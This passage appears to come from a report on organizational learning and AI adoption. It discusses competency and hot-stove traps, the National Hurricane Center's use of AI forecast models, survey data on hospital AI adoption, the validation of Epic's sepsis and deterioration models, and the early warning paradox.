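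The number of uses a new routine needs to catch up also grows in proportion to past experience with the old one. A ward that had used the old routine 10,000 times would need about 3,280 uses of the new one to match it. The most practiced institutions may therefore have the most trouble seeing a new tool's advantage.

Hospitals could shorten the wait by sharing what they learn. If seven hospitals each ran a 50-case pilot and every lesson carried over, their combined 350 cases would be enough to match the old routine. Levinthal and March (1993), in *The Myopia of Learning*, cite research showing that one operating unit can use lessons from another. Some lessons probably wouldn't carry over, though, because much depends on how the staff of a particular ward work together.

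### Exploration and exploitation

The competency trap is part of a wider problem of how organizations divide their effort. March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, distinguished exploration, such as searching and experimenting, from exploitation, such as refining and using what an organization already knows how to do. An organization that only explores spends its effort on many experiments and never gets good at anything, while one that only exploits can get stuck with a worse procedure than others it could have found.

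March argued that learning from experience tends to favor exploitation, the refinement of existing methods, because its benefits are more certain, come sooner and are closer to the people doing the work. A nurse who finds a quicker way to complete the existing chart saves time that afternoon, whereas a trial of new monitoring software might save lives in three years, perhaps on another ward, or might achieve nothing. Each improvement to the old procedure also makes trying a new one look less attractive.

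Levinthal and March add that success in one part of an organization reduces the pressure on another part to change. If nurses become good at working around a poor alert, for example, the software team has less reason to fix it. Organizations also tend to promote managers associated with success, and those managers often keep their influence after conditions have changed. The person who decides whether to replace a warning system may be someone who was promoted for introducing it.

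March simulated how an organization can learn too quickly. The organization had 50 people and an official set of beliefs about 30 features of reality. In each period people adopted some of the official beliefs, while the official beliefs shifted toward those of people who knew more. Eventually everyone held the same beliefs, but these were not always correct. They were more accurate when people had been slow to adopt the official beliefs, because the organization could learn only from people who still disagreed with it.

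A hospital that trains newcomers very quickly in its existing protocol may therefore lose the people who could have shown it a better way. However, the simulation does not include the harm that wrong beliefs can cause, which matters in a hospital because a nurse who is slow to adopt a sound protocol can harm patients.

### The hot-stove effect

In the learning-curve example, the new routine really was more expensive during the pilot. A pilot can also make a good tool look bad by chance. If the organization then drops the tool, it stops collecting the evidence that would have corrected the mistake. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) calls this the hot-stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, or on a cold one. Denrell and March offered the effect as an alternative to the common explanation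 that resistance to change comes from a cautious temperament or culture.

Suppose 50% of a new tool's alerts are useful, compared with 40% for the old tool. A hundred wards each try the new tool on four alerts and keep it if at least two are useful. By chance, about 31 of the wards will see fewer than two useful alerts and drop the better tool.

Suppose the wards run the same trial on a tool that is worse than the old one, with only 30% of its alerts useful. About 35 wards will happen to see two or more useful alerts and keep it, but as they use it more, they will discover that it is poor and drop it. The 31 wards that rejected the good tool never discover their mistake, because they no longer see its alerts.

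The errors therefore don't cancel out. In the 31 wards that rejected the good tool, an average of 20% of alerts were useful. If the other 69 eventually learn the true figure of 50%, the average estimate across all 100 wards will be about 41%. The tool will have a worse reputation than it deserves, even though every ward reported its results honestly.

A ward can form a biased opinion of a tool even without abandoning it completely. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the argument to learners who use a disappointing option less often and so gather less evidence about it.

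### Why foresight does not remove the bias

*Revisiting the competency trap* (Denrell and Le Mens, 2020) shows that managers would not avoid the competency trap just by thinking further ahead and experimenting more. The paper analyzes a rational learner that looks ahead and follows the best possible strategy for balancing exploration and exploitation. It still learns to prefer options that start well and get worse with practice over options that start badly and improve, even when the two have the same expected value.

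In an article for Warwick Business School, Denrell explains the result with four kinds of option: those that start well and stay good, start well and decline, start badly and improve, or start badly and stay bad. After a good start, the learner continues and finds out whether the option declines. After a bad start, the learner has reason to stop, since the option may never improve, and so never finds out whether it would have. The same one-sided correction of errors produces the hot-stove effect. Here, though, lack of practice is enough to make the early results poor, even without bad luck.

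Denrell goes further and argues that firms should not try to avoid the trap. They would have to persist with many poor options to find the few that improve, and in his simulations the losses from doing so outweighed the gains. His example is Kodak, which invented the digital camera in 1975 and went bankrupt in 2012 after digital cameras had destroyed the market for film. In 1981 Kodak estimated, fairly accurately, that it had about 10 years to prepare. Its failure looks foolish in hindsight, but people seldom study firms that may have ruined themselves by investing in digital cameras too early.

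This is a good defense of managers who rejected a new tool on the evidence they had, but it is less convincing as advice to a whole health system. A hospital that runs a long pilot pays the full cost but keeps only part of the benefit, because other hospitals can learn from the results. So a national health service could be right to pay for a longer pilot than any single hospital would choose. Also, Denrell's learner can find out about an option only by using it, while some institutions can judge a tool without relying on it.

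### Capability traps and sunk costs

Sometimes staff know a tool is better but have no time to learn it. Nelson Repenning and John Sterman of MIT described a capability trap, in which an organization cuts prevention to meet today's workload. The cuts lead to more failures, which leave even less time for prevention.

A hypothetical maintenance crew has 100 hours of labor a week. It spends 30 on prevention and 70 on repairing 14 breakdowns, at five hours each. Every weekly hour of prevention it gives up eventually adds 0.3 breakdowns a week, or 1.5 hours of repairs. To clear a backlog, the crew cuts prevention to 20 hours. This seems to work for a few weeks, because breakdowns have not yet risen. Then they reach 17 a week, which takes 85 hours and leaves 15 for prevention. The next increase leaves 7.5 hours, and the one after that leaves none.

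Software that forecasts breakdowns could help this crew more than most, but someone would need time to learn it, and the crew's commanders may not see why they should free up that time. Repenning and Sterman called their 2001 article *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*. A mechanic who works through the night to repair an engine gets thanked, but nobody sees the breakdown that another mechanic prevented by replacing a part a month earlier.

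Sunk-cost reasoning means continuing with something because of money already spent on it that can't be recovered. Suppose a hospital paid $2 million for a warning system, and a rival system would be cheaper to run and more accurate from the first day. The $2 million is gone whichever system the hospital uses, so it should not affect the choice. In a competency trap, by contrast, staff have built up skill with the old tool that makes it easier for them to use today.

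People who supported a decision can also defend it when it fails. Levitt and March cite research in which advocates of a policy tended to interpret failure as a sign that nobody had pursued it vigorously enough. An executive who bought a disappointing alert system might respond by paying for more training. That could also be the right response to a competency trap, which is one reason it is hard to tell a competency trap from an executive defending a past decision.

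### Telling the explanations apart

| Explanation | Why the better tool stays unused | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Competency trap | Staff have had too little practice with it | Results improve with use, and staff new to both tools do better with it |
| Hot-stove effect | It did badly in an early trial by chance | A larger trial finds it better from the start |
| Capability trap | Today's failures use up the time needed to learn it | Units take it up when they get spare hours |
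| Sunk-cost reasoning | Switching would mean admitting a loss | A new manager switches although the results have not changed |

A pilot can provide some of this evidence if it reports results in the order they occurred. In the learning-curve example, the average cost over the 50 pilot cases is about 45, well above the cost of the last case. A hospital that looked only at the average would compare 45 with 25 and miss that the cost was still falling. Newly hired staff offer another test because they have no practice with either routine. In the example, they would find the new one cheaper from the first use.

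These problems need different remedies. A silent trial can correct a hot-stove effect by supplying more evidence about the tool, but it does little for a competency trap, because staff cannot practice responding to alerts they never see. Extra hours would help a crew in a capability trap but would not persuade an executive who refuses to write off a purchase.

Several explanations can apply at once. An overworked ward is likely to run a short pilot, which can fail because of bad luck or lack of practice. Sometimes none of them applies. Nearly all the early warning alerts that Duke's nurses saw over several years were false, so a few unlucky cases don't explain why the nurses gave up on them. Structural inertia might also lead an institution to reject a tool that it knows is better and has time to learn.

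### The US National Hurricane Center

The US National Hurricane Center, whose forecasts officials use to decide whether to evacuate people, seemed a likely place for a competency trap. Its forecasters had spent decades working successfully with models that calculate the weather from the laws of physics. Over about two decades, errors in forecasting an Atlantic storm's position one to three days ahead had fallen by about 75%. Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, quotes the hurricane researcher Brian McNoldy as saying that meteorologists are uncomfortable with AI models because they can't tell why a forecast is right.

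Even so, the center adopted AI quickly. WPLG Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) dates the first AI weather models to around 2022. In June 2025 the center's director, Michael Brennan, told FOX Weather that the center would evaluate them against its traditional models that year. Forecasters began using AI models in operations late that month, according to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). In 2026 the center added a Google DeepMind model to some of its consensus aids, which combine several models' forecasts.

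The center could move this fast partly because it already had a way to judge a new model. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report*, explain the method. Every six hours the center forecasts a storm's position and strongest winds at eight times over the next five days. After the season, staff work out where the storm actually went and measure how far off each forecast was. They then compare the error with that of a simple baseline, which uses the storm's current motion and the history of past storms but no information about the present state of the atmosphere:

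skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) ÷ baseline error

A skill of zero means the forecast was no better than the baseline. In the Atlantic in 2025, the center's two-day forecasts of a storm's position were off by 53 nautical miles on average and had a skill of 72%, so the baseline must have been off by about 190 nautical miles. Comparing forecasts with a baseline matters because storms are easier to predict in some seasons than in others.

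Staff score the outside models in the same way and on the same set of storms as the official forecast. This is how the DeepMind model compared:

| Season | Storm's position | Storm's strength |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, 2025 | DeepMind slightly better up to three days ahead | Official forecast better at 12 hours and four days, otherwise similar |
| Eastern Pacific, 2025 | DeepMind better from two to five days ahead | Official forecast among the best at every range |
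| Atlantic and Pacific, 2026, to September 6 | DeepMind better, by up to 30% at five days | Similar |

The 2025 results come from Cangialosi and colleagues and leave out the first few storms because the DeepMind model was not yet available. The 2026 figures come from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, and appear in Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026). They cover only part of the season, but the model did well again in October. Meszaros reports that it correctly predicted from the outset that Hurricane Isaias would hit the western Florida Panhandle, when conventional models first pointed toward Louisiana. The center's forecast of the storm's strength was better than the model's.

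Forecasters also acted on the AI models' output. Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin write in *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview* that AI models and improved regional models gave forecasters the confidence to predict more sudden increases in a storm's strength. In their example, the National Hurricane Center warned almost three days ahead that Hurricane Melissa would strike Jamaica as a Category 5 hurricane, the most severe kind, while it was still a Category 1. The center had never before made such a forecast for so weak a hurricane. It is hard to say how much AI contributed, since the center's forecasts of Melissa's strength were more accurate than every model's at nearly every forecast range.

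This case partly fits Levitt and March's account, because they expected a large gap in potential to break the trap. The DeepMind model was among the best almost immediately, although McNoldy told Meszaros that new models usually take years to refine. Forecasters did not have to put up with a long period of poor results, so we can't tell from this case how the center would have treated a model that started badly.

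The center also needed little practice to use the model. The model predicts a storm's position and strength, as the older models do, so forecasters could compare them directly and keep all their existing tools. One of the center's consensus aids weights its component models by past performance, and a model in that kind of blend can gain influence as its record improves. A hospital that installs an early warning tool needs far more practice, because it has to change who visits which patient and when.

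The AI model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts may provide a better test. In 2025 it predicted storms' positions well, but according to Lowry, its forecasts of their strength were worse than a simple estimate from past storms. In August 2026 its developers introduced a correction that cut errors in predicted strength by two thirds in tests on the 2025 storms. The correction does not yet apply to the sets of multiple forecasts that professionals mostly use. If it works there too, the usual scoring should show the improvement, and researchers will be able to see how quickly forecasters begin to trust a model that did badly at first.

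There may still be a mild form of the trap at the center. By 2026 the center's official five-day forecasts of storm position were considerably less accurate than those of a model its forecasters could see. The forecasters may be giving too much weight to older models they know better. They also have a good reason to depart from the most accurate model, because its predictions can change sharply from one run to the next. Lowry explains that the center accepts some loss of accuracy to keep its forecasts steady, because a forecast that jumps every six hours is a poor basis for ordering an evacuation. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, the DeepMind model had the smallest errors, but its forecasts at first shifted erratically.

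The center could find out which explanation is right by smoothing the DeepMind forecasts until they were as steady as its own. If the smoothed forecasts were still more accurate, steadiness could not explain the whole difference.

The center's scoring deals with the problem that Denrell and Le Mens identified, because staff can keep scoring a model even if forecasters ignore it. This works because a hurricane takes the same path whatever anyone predicts. Hospitals cannot copy the method so easily. When a nurse responds to a correct alert and the patient recovers, the alert can look like a false alarm in the records, so a tool that staff use well may appear less accurate than one they ignore.

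## Misplaced adoption and the evidence from hospitals

Hospitals can adopt AI quickly and still put it in the wrong place, because they seldom get clear evidence of whether a tool prevents harm. The National Hurricane Center, by contrast, can see within days whether a model predicted a storm correctly. When hospitals lack that feedback, they may choose a tool because their software supplier offers it, because it brings in money or shows results quickly, or because other hospitals have it.

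### What makes adoption misplaced

To recognize misplaced adoption, we need to compare where a hospital has put its tools with where they could prevent the most harm. The amount they could prevent in each place depends on how much harm occurs there and how much of it a tool could prevent.

Suppose a hospital can afford one AI project this year. Forty of its patients die each year after staff notice their decline too late. A warning tool would raise alerts for 30 of them, staff would reach 20 in time, and treatment would save five. The other option is AI note-taking software, which listens to a doctor's conversation with a patient and drafts the clinical note, and would save each doctor half an hour a day. If the hospital chooses note-taking because the saved time will be visible within a month, its adoption is misplaced.

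That judgment depends on what staff do with the alerts. If staff answered only 14% of alerts, as Duke's nurses did, they would reach about four of the 30 patients and save one. Note-taking software might also prevent some harm indirectly. Yang and Graetz (2026), in *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors*, cite research that links paperwork to burnout among clinicians, and burnout to medical errors. A hospital whose staff ignore most alerts might reasonably buy the note-taking software and improve how staff respond to alerts before paying for more alerts.

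National surveys of hospital AI count the tools in use, but not the deaths or injuries each tool could prevent. They are therefore good evidence of where hospitals have put AI, but only indirect evidence that hospitals have put it in the wrong place.

### What hospitals use AI for

The federal survey by Chang and colleagues, published in September 2025, could be read as evidence of misplaced adoption. Among hospitals that used predictive AI, the share using it for billing rose from 36% in 2023 to 61% in 2024, and the share using it for scheduling rose from 51% to 67%. The share using it to monitor health stayed near 34%.

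However, the "monitor health" category is narrower than it sounds. The 2025 questionnaire gives wearable devices as its example. An early warning score on a ward belongs under predicting risks for inpatients, and 92% of hospitals with predictive AI already used it to predict those risks in 2023. That left less room for growth than in billing, which partly explains why billing grew faster.

Using a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 81% of hospitals used some AI. Some 77% used generative AI, which produces text such as notes and messages, and 69% used predictive AI.

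| Use of AI | Share of all hospitals, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Drafting notes from conversations | 73% |
| Predicting risks for inpatients | 70% |
| Helping to interpret medical images | 55% |
| Simplifying billing | 53% |
| Scheduling | 53% |
| Recommending treatments | 41% |
| Monitoring health | 39% |

These figures can't be compared directly with those from 2024, because the earlier percentages for each use cover only hospitals that had predictive AI, while these cover all hospitals. The 2025 survey also counts tools that run outside the electronic health record.

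Note-taking software has spread fast compared with predictive tools, which hospitals have had in some form for decades. It has also spread to hospitals that don't use risk prediction. In 2025, 12% of hospitals used generative AI without any predictive AI, and only 3% did the reverse. Critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural, were 8 percentage points less likely than otherwise similar hospitals to use predictive AI, but Richwine and colleagues found no clear difference for generative AI. They suggest hospitals see note-taking as less risky than prediction, and that it depends less on well-organized patient data.

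Poon, Lemak and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, asked 43 nonprofit health systems in autumn 2024 how far they had got with each of 37 uses of AI. Note-taking was the only use that every system was working on, but many of those projects were still pilots.

| Use of AI | At least in development | Running in some areas or everywhere | Running everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
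| Note-taking | 100% | 60% | 14% |
| Detecting sepsis early | 88% | 67% | 48% |
| Predicting deterioration | 91% | 56% | 37% |
| Radiology and other imaging | 95% | 90% | 40% |
| Medical coding for billing | 83% | 45% | 24% |

More health systems used tools for detecting sepsis than for taking notes, and far more had deployed sepsis detection everywhere. Sepsis, an extreme response to infection that can damage organs, is a leading cause of death in US hospitals, so it made sense to adopt sepsis tools more widely than tools for paperwork.

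The health systems were less satisfied with the results. Among those working on each kind of tool, 53% reported a high degree of success with clinical documentation, 38% with risk prediction, 23% with billing and related work, and 19% with diagnosis. These are executives' impressions, and executives can much more easily see that doctors like a note-taking tool than that a sepsis alert saved a patient.

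### Why tools go where they are easy to adopt

Many hospitals get AI from the company that supplies their electronic health record. In 2024, 90% of hospitals with records from Epic, the market leader, used predictive AI, compared with 50% of hospitals with other records. Some of this gap could exist because Epic's customers are larger or richer. But after adjusting for size, profit margin and membership in a multihospital system, Richwine and colleagues found that Epic's customers were still 21 percentage points more likely to use predictive AI in 2025. Hospitals using AI from their record supplier also had about 2.5 more uses for AI than other adopters.

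A hospital that uses a tool from its electronic health record supplier does not need a new contract or a new data connection. It may therefore install that tool before a better one from another company, or before one for a more serious problem. This convenience explains the growth in the use of AI for billing less well. Chang and colleagues found that 73% of hospitals that got predictive AI only from other sources used it for billing, compared with 58% of those that used their record supplier's AI.

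Billing tools can pay for themselves. A hospital can count the claims that insurers pay sooner or no longer reject, while the savings from preventing a case of sepsis are harder to identify and may go to the insurer. HIT Consultant (2026) cites a survey of 519 finance leaders in which 80% of health systems were exploring, piloting or implementing generative AI for billing and collections in 2025, up 38 points in under two years. "Exploring" can mean very little, and a more recent survey found 37% using it. Financial pressure is one reason health systems are embracing AI, according to the chief executive of the firm behind a 2026 survey of 120 of them, quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI*.

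Executives tend to give reasons other than money. When Poon and colleagues asked health systems for their top two goals in using AI, 72% chose reducing the burden on staff, 56% chose patient safety and quality, and few chose finances. Executives at nonprofits may be reluctant to put money first, but adoption patterns give their account some support. After adjusting for other differences, Yang and Graetz estimated that 70% of nonprofit hospitals using Epic's electronic health record had adopted AI note-taking by June 2025, compared with 29% of for-profit ones. If note-taking were an obvious source of profit, for-profit hospitals would probably have adopted it sooner. Money seems to explain the adoption of billing tools better than the adoption of note-taking.

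Administrative tools can also harm patients. In the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*, the health policy researcher Paige Nong warns that predictive tools for billing and scheduling can create barriers to care. For example, a clinic might double-book patients whom its software expects to miss appointments. Those who do come would wait longest. A hospital that tests only its clinical AI could miss this harm.

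Note-taking software also has the advantage that its results are easier to measure. A hospital can count within weeks how many doctors use the software and how long their notes take. To measure a warning tool's effect, it has to estimate what would have happened to patients without the tool. In the survey by Poon and colleagues, 74% of health systems always measured how much staff used an AI tool, while 17% always measured its effect on health disparities. Yang and Graetz write that most studies of note-taking software have also examined short-term effects on clinicians, such as time spent on documentation, and that its effects on patients still need study.

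Hospitals may also copy one another. DiMaggio and Powell (1983), in *The Iron Cage Revisited*, argued that organizations facing uncertainty imitate others that seem successful or legitimate, and so become more alike even when this does not make them more effective. A hospital that cannot tell whether a tool works may treat a famous hospital's purchase of it as evidence that it does. Executives can also cite that purchase in their defense if the tool fails. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025) describes predictive AI as increasingly "table stakes" and warns executives of rising competitive pressure.

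*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) lists imitation among the likely reasons for the rapid spread of generative AI but does not test it. Rapid spread is weak evidence of imitation, because hospitals would also rush to buy a tool that worked. One way to separate the two explanations is to check whether the hospitals that most need a tool adopt it more often. Yang and Graetz found that they did, but only modestly, with 73% of hospitals with the heaviest staff workloads adopting AI note-taking, compared with 62% of those with the lightest. Need seems to matter, but most of the least busy hospitals had the tool too, so imitation could still explain much of the adoption.

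### Immature tools and the case of Epic's sepsis model

In a survey by Poon and colleagues, 77% of health systems ranked immature AI tools among their top two barriers to adoption, while only 17% named low use by clinicians and 7% named a lack of support from leaders. The concern about immature tools may reflect sound judgment, or it may come from executives whose short pilots failed through bad luck or lack of practice. Finding out requires evidence of how well the tools perform, and researchers have examined Epic's sepsis model more closely than most.

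Epic released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test of it covering 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. According to NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute, the model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%, although it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. It caught the other 843 cases, so roughly one in eight of the about 6,900 stays with alerts involved sepsis.

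At Michigan, the model scored patients who developed sepsis above those who didn't in 63% of comparisons. Random guessing would get 50%, and Epic had reported 76% to 83%.

Some of the difference came from how each side defined sepsis. In the University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered too imprecise about when sepsis begins. Timing matters because an alert is of little use once doctors have started treatment. The tool's first version used antibiotic orders as an input, so a patient's score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection.

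Later tests confirmed that the model was weak, so hospitals that called it immature were right. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined results from 11 sites and found an average ranking accuracy of 65%, with individual sites ranging from 54% to 72%.

The same review shows that immaturity cannot explain the whole pattern of adoption. Epic's deterioration index had an average ranking accuracy of 79%, close to the 80% in Epic's own tests. Its model for predicting missed appointments scored 62%, compared with the 77% Epic reported, though only two studies had tested it. If hospitals chose tools by accuracy, scheduling tools would have little advantage over clinical ones. Hospitals may tolerate more errors in scheduling because those errors are rarely fatal, and that would be reasonable.

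Epic released a second version of the sepsis model in November 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, each of which had first adjusted the model using data from its own past patients. They set the alert threshold in each system so that both versions would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

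| Result across the four health systems | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking accuracy | 65% to 84% | 82% to 92% |
| Patients with an alert who developed sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

Version 2 was better at every site. Its correct alerts came a median of two to ten hours before patients met the criteria for sepsis, depending on the health system, which could give staff time to act. But staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours.

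The 60% figure also excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour of care. Wong and colleagues left them out because Version 2 is unreliable in that hour if no blood count is available. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so catching 60% of the rest means catching about 42% of the total.

Hospitals have been slow to replace version 1. Epic told the researchers that in August 2025, nearly three years after version 2 was released, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals used version 2 and more than 100 organizations still used version 1. Caution doesn't explain this well, because a cautious hospital should have switched off version 1, which had performed badly in public tests since 2021. Caution might explain why a hospital held off on version 2, since results from outside tests at several sites appeared only in February 2026.

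A competency trap is not a convincing explanation either, because the four health systems changed versions without changing how staff responded to alerts. Structural inertia or a shortage of time seems more likely, since someone has to train version 2 on the hospital's own records and choose a new threshold. Some of the remaining hospitals may have good local results with version 1, which reached 84% ranking accuracy at its best site in the study. Hospitals that have not checked their own results cannot use this to justify keeping version 1.

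### Whether the alerts help patients

An accurate alert can still fail to help patients, and few studies have measured what happens to them. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024), one of the more careful of these studies, examined the Epic Deterioration Index on four general medical units at Stanford Hospital. The index scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. When a score reached 65, the software alerted the nurse and the doctor, who then met to go through a checklist of possible causes and consider what to do.

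The researchers compared patients whose highest score was just below 65 with those whose highest score was just above it. The two groups were about equally ill, but only patients who scored 65 or above set off an alert. If bad outcomes drop suddenly at that score, the alert and the meeting are the likely reason. This method, called a regression discontinuity design, is the best alternative to assigning patients at random.

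Of 9,938 patients, about 950 had a highest score within seven points of the threshold of 65. For patients at the threshold, the intervention reduced the chance of an emergency team call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest by 10.4 percentage points, with a margin of error from 0.8 to 20.1 points. The researchers found no such drop at 65 in data from before the program began, which makes a coincidence less likely.

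The effect on deaths was close to zero, plus or minus about six percentage points, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit or a real harm. The main result was also somewhat fragile, because its margin of error included zero when Gallo and colleagues added patients more than nine points from the threshold.

The outcome they chose is also hard to interpret, because staff decide when to make an emergency call or transfer a patient to intensive care. If a meeting has already brought a doctor to the bedside, the nurse has less reason to call the emergency team, so the count falls whether or not the patient is better off. A lower count may still reflect a real improvement, because earlier treatment can make a transfer unnecessary.

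Kaiser Permanente has stronger evidence on deaths, though the study design is weaker. Its hospitals introduced their deterioration alerts at different times, so *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar et al., 2020) compared patients who reached the alert threshold where the program was running with similar patients where it had not yet begun. The 16% lower risk of death within 30 days comes from this comparison. Gallo and colleagues warn that such comparisons are open to bias even with 43,949 patients, since care can improve over the same years for other reasons.

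Stanford and Kaiser both paired the alert with a planned response. The index Stanford used had been less accurate than NEWS at Yale New Haven, so Stanford's result suggests that a good response can make up for some of a model's weakness. Neither study can separate the effect of the software from that of the people around it, so a hospital that buys only the software should not expect these results.

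The evidence for sepsis alerts is similar. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (Al-Juhani, Desoky and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 11 studies of machine learning tools in emergency departments. In a randomized trial, 68% of patients received antibiotics within an hour when staff had the alert, compared with 60% under standard care. The evidence that patients did better was inconsistent across the studies.

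Faster action does not always help. *The early warning paradox* (Logan Ellis, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) describes two randomized trials of pop-up alerts for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. Doctors gave more of the recommended care in one trial and more often stopped drugs that can damage the kidneys in the other, but neither trial found a benefit for patients. At the non-teaching hospitals in the first trial, 15.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 8.6% in the other group. Results for one subset of hospitals can mislead, but a gap this large is a good reason to test alerts before assuming they are harmless.

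### The early warning paradox

A successful rescue can look like a false alarm in a hospital's records, so a tool appears less accurate the more patients it helps staff to save. Logan Ellis and colleagues call this the early warning paradox.

The imaginary ward of 1,000 patients shows how large the effect can be. Without treatment, 20 patients would deteriorate. The tool raises correct alerts for 16 of them and false alerts for 98 others. The table shows what the records would contain if staff rescued none, half or all of the 16.

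| Patients rescued | Deteriorations in the records | Of these, preceded by an alert | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent share of alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 16 | 80% | 14% |
| 8 | 12 | 8 | 67% | 7% |
| 16 | 4 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The tool is equally good in all three rows. If staff rescued everyone it identified, an analyst with only the records would conclude that the tool was useless.

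Logan Ellis and colleagues illustrated the problem with data from King's College Hospital in London. They compared how well a patient's age and level of hemoglobin, the substance that carries oxygen in the blood, predicted death within 24 hours. Hemoglobin did no better than chance, and age did far better. But low hemoglobin can mean that a patient is bleeding, which doctors can often treat, so a doctor called about a bleeding patient should still see that patient rather than the oldest one. Treatment may have weakened the link between low hemoglobin and death, but it can't change a patient's age.

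This matters for new models because developers usually train them on old hospital records, where patients whom staff rescued look like patients who were never in danger. A model trained on these records may learn to identify patients who will die whatever staff do, and then outperform the existing warning score when tested on the same records. A hospital that replaced its score because of that result could prevent fewer deaths, even though the new tool predicted them more accurately.

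The paradox can explain poor accuracy only when staff act on alerts and the treatment works. Nurses at Duke ignored 86% of alerts, so it can explain very little of the high rate of false alarms there.

Acting on alerts can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if, among other things, doctors had ordered cultures and given antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, which makes the patient more likely to meet the definition and the alert more likely to be counted as correct. To check for this, the researchers compared sepsis rates before and after version 2 went live and found no significant change. This is some evidence against both distortions, because widespread rescues should have lowered the rate and extra testing should have raised it, although the two effects could have canceled out.

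A silent trial avoids both problems, but it cannot show whether the alerts help. Logan Ellis and colleagues recommend randomized trials to test that before hospitals adopt a model widely.

### Local validation and the pace of adoption

Local validation means testing a tool on the institution's own cases before relying on it. The sepsis study shows why hospitals need this even when a model has done well elsewhere. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan had to set its alert threshold at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could set its threshold at 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer cases, and the software would not have alerted staff to the problem.

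Many hospitals do not test every model. Chang and colleagues report that 71% of hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 had evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy, up from 63% a year earlier. For bias, the figure was 57%, up from 44%. These answers show that someone ran a test, but not whether the hospital changed or rejected a model as a result.

Everson and colleagues used the 2024 survey to see whether hospitals that test their predictive models also adopt generative AI more cautiously. They counted how many of three checks (accuracy, bias and monitoring after launch) each hospital applied to all or most of its predictive models.

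| Checks applied | Already using generative AI | Planning to within a year | Later, no plans or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 19% | 52% |
| One | 61% | 18% | 21% |
| Two | 55% | 21% | 24% |
| All three | 40% | 40% | 20% |

Hospitals that did all three checks were less likely to be using generative AI already than hospitals that did one or two, but no more likely to put it off indefinitely, and many planned to start within a year. Everson and colleagues then compared hospitals that were using generative AI or planned to within a year, adjusting for size, ownership, record supplier and other differences. Those that did all three checks were 12.1 percentage points less likely to have started than those that did only one, with a margin of error from 4.5 to 19.6 points.

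Hospitals that did no checks were slow as well, and more than half of them had no plans for the coming year. A survey that recorded only the date of adoption would group some of the most careful hospitals with some of the least prepared. The careful ones could probably have started sooner but chose to wait, while the others may have lacked the staff or money.

The survey captured a single point in time, so it cannot prove that testing made hospitals more cautious. Large hospital chains may also affect the numbers, because one decision at headquarters can appear as dozens of separate answers. Among for-profit hospitals, for example, 51% planned to start within a year and only 7% already had.

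Most of the hospitals that planned to start using generative AI in 2025 probably did. About 56% of hospitals had it in their electronic health record in 2024 or planned to add it within a year, and Richwine and colleagues found it in 61% of hospitals in 2025. The surveys did not cover how the hospitals that waited used the extra year. If they tested the software on their own patients, the delay may have been worthwhile, but if they only waited for other hospitals to go first, they learned little about how it would work in their own wards.

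## Nominal oversight: checks that do not change decisions

A hospital can put an AI tool in the right place and assign someone to check its output, but still get no protection because the checks rarely change decisions. Duke's first early warning alert came close to this kind of nominal oversight.

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, explained why organizations keep checks that do not change decisions. Funders, regulators and courts expect certain structures, such as a safety committee or a written policy, and an organization gains legitimacy by setting them up, whether or not they help it do its work. If the structures get in the way, the organization can keep them without changing how it works, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. People assume in good faith that their colleagues are doing their jobs, and they avoid the close inspection that would expose the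 gap between the structure and the work.

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, describe two forms of decoupling identified in later research. In the first, an organization adopts a policy but does not carry it out. In the second, staff carry out the policy faithfully, but it does not achieve its purpose. An inspector can detect the first by asking whether reviews take place, but usually has to count the errors that reviews catch to detect the second.

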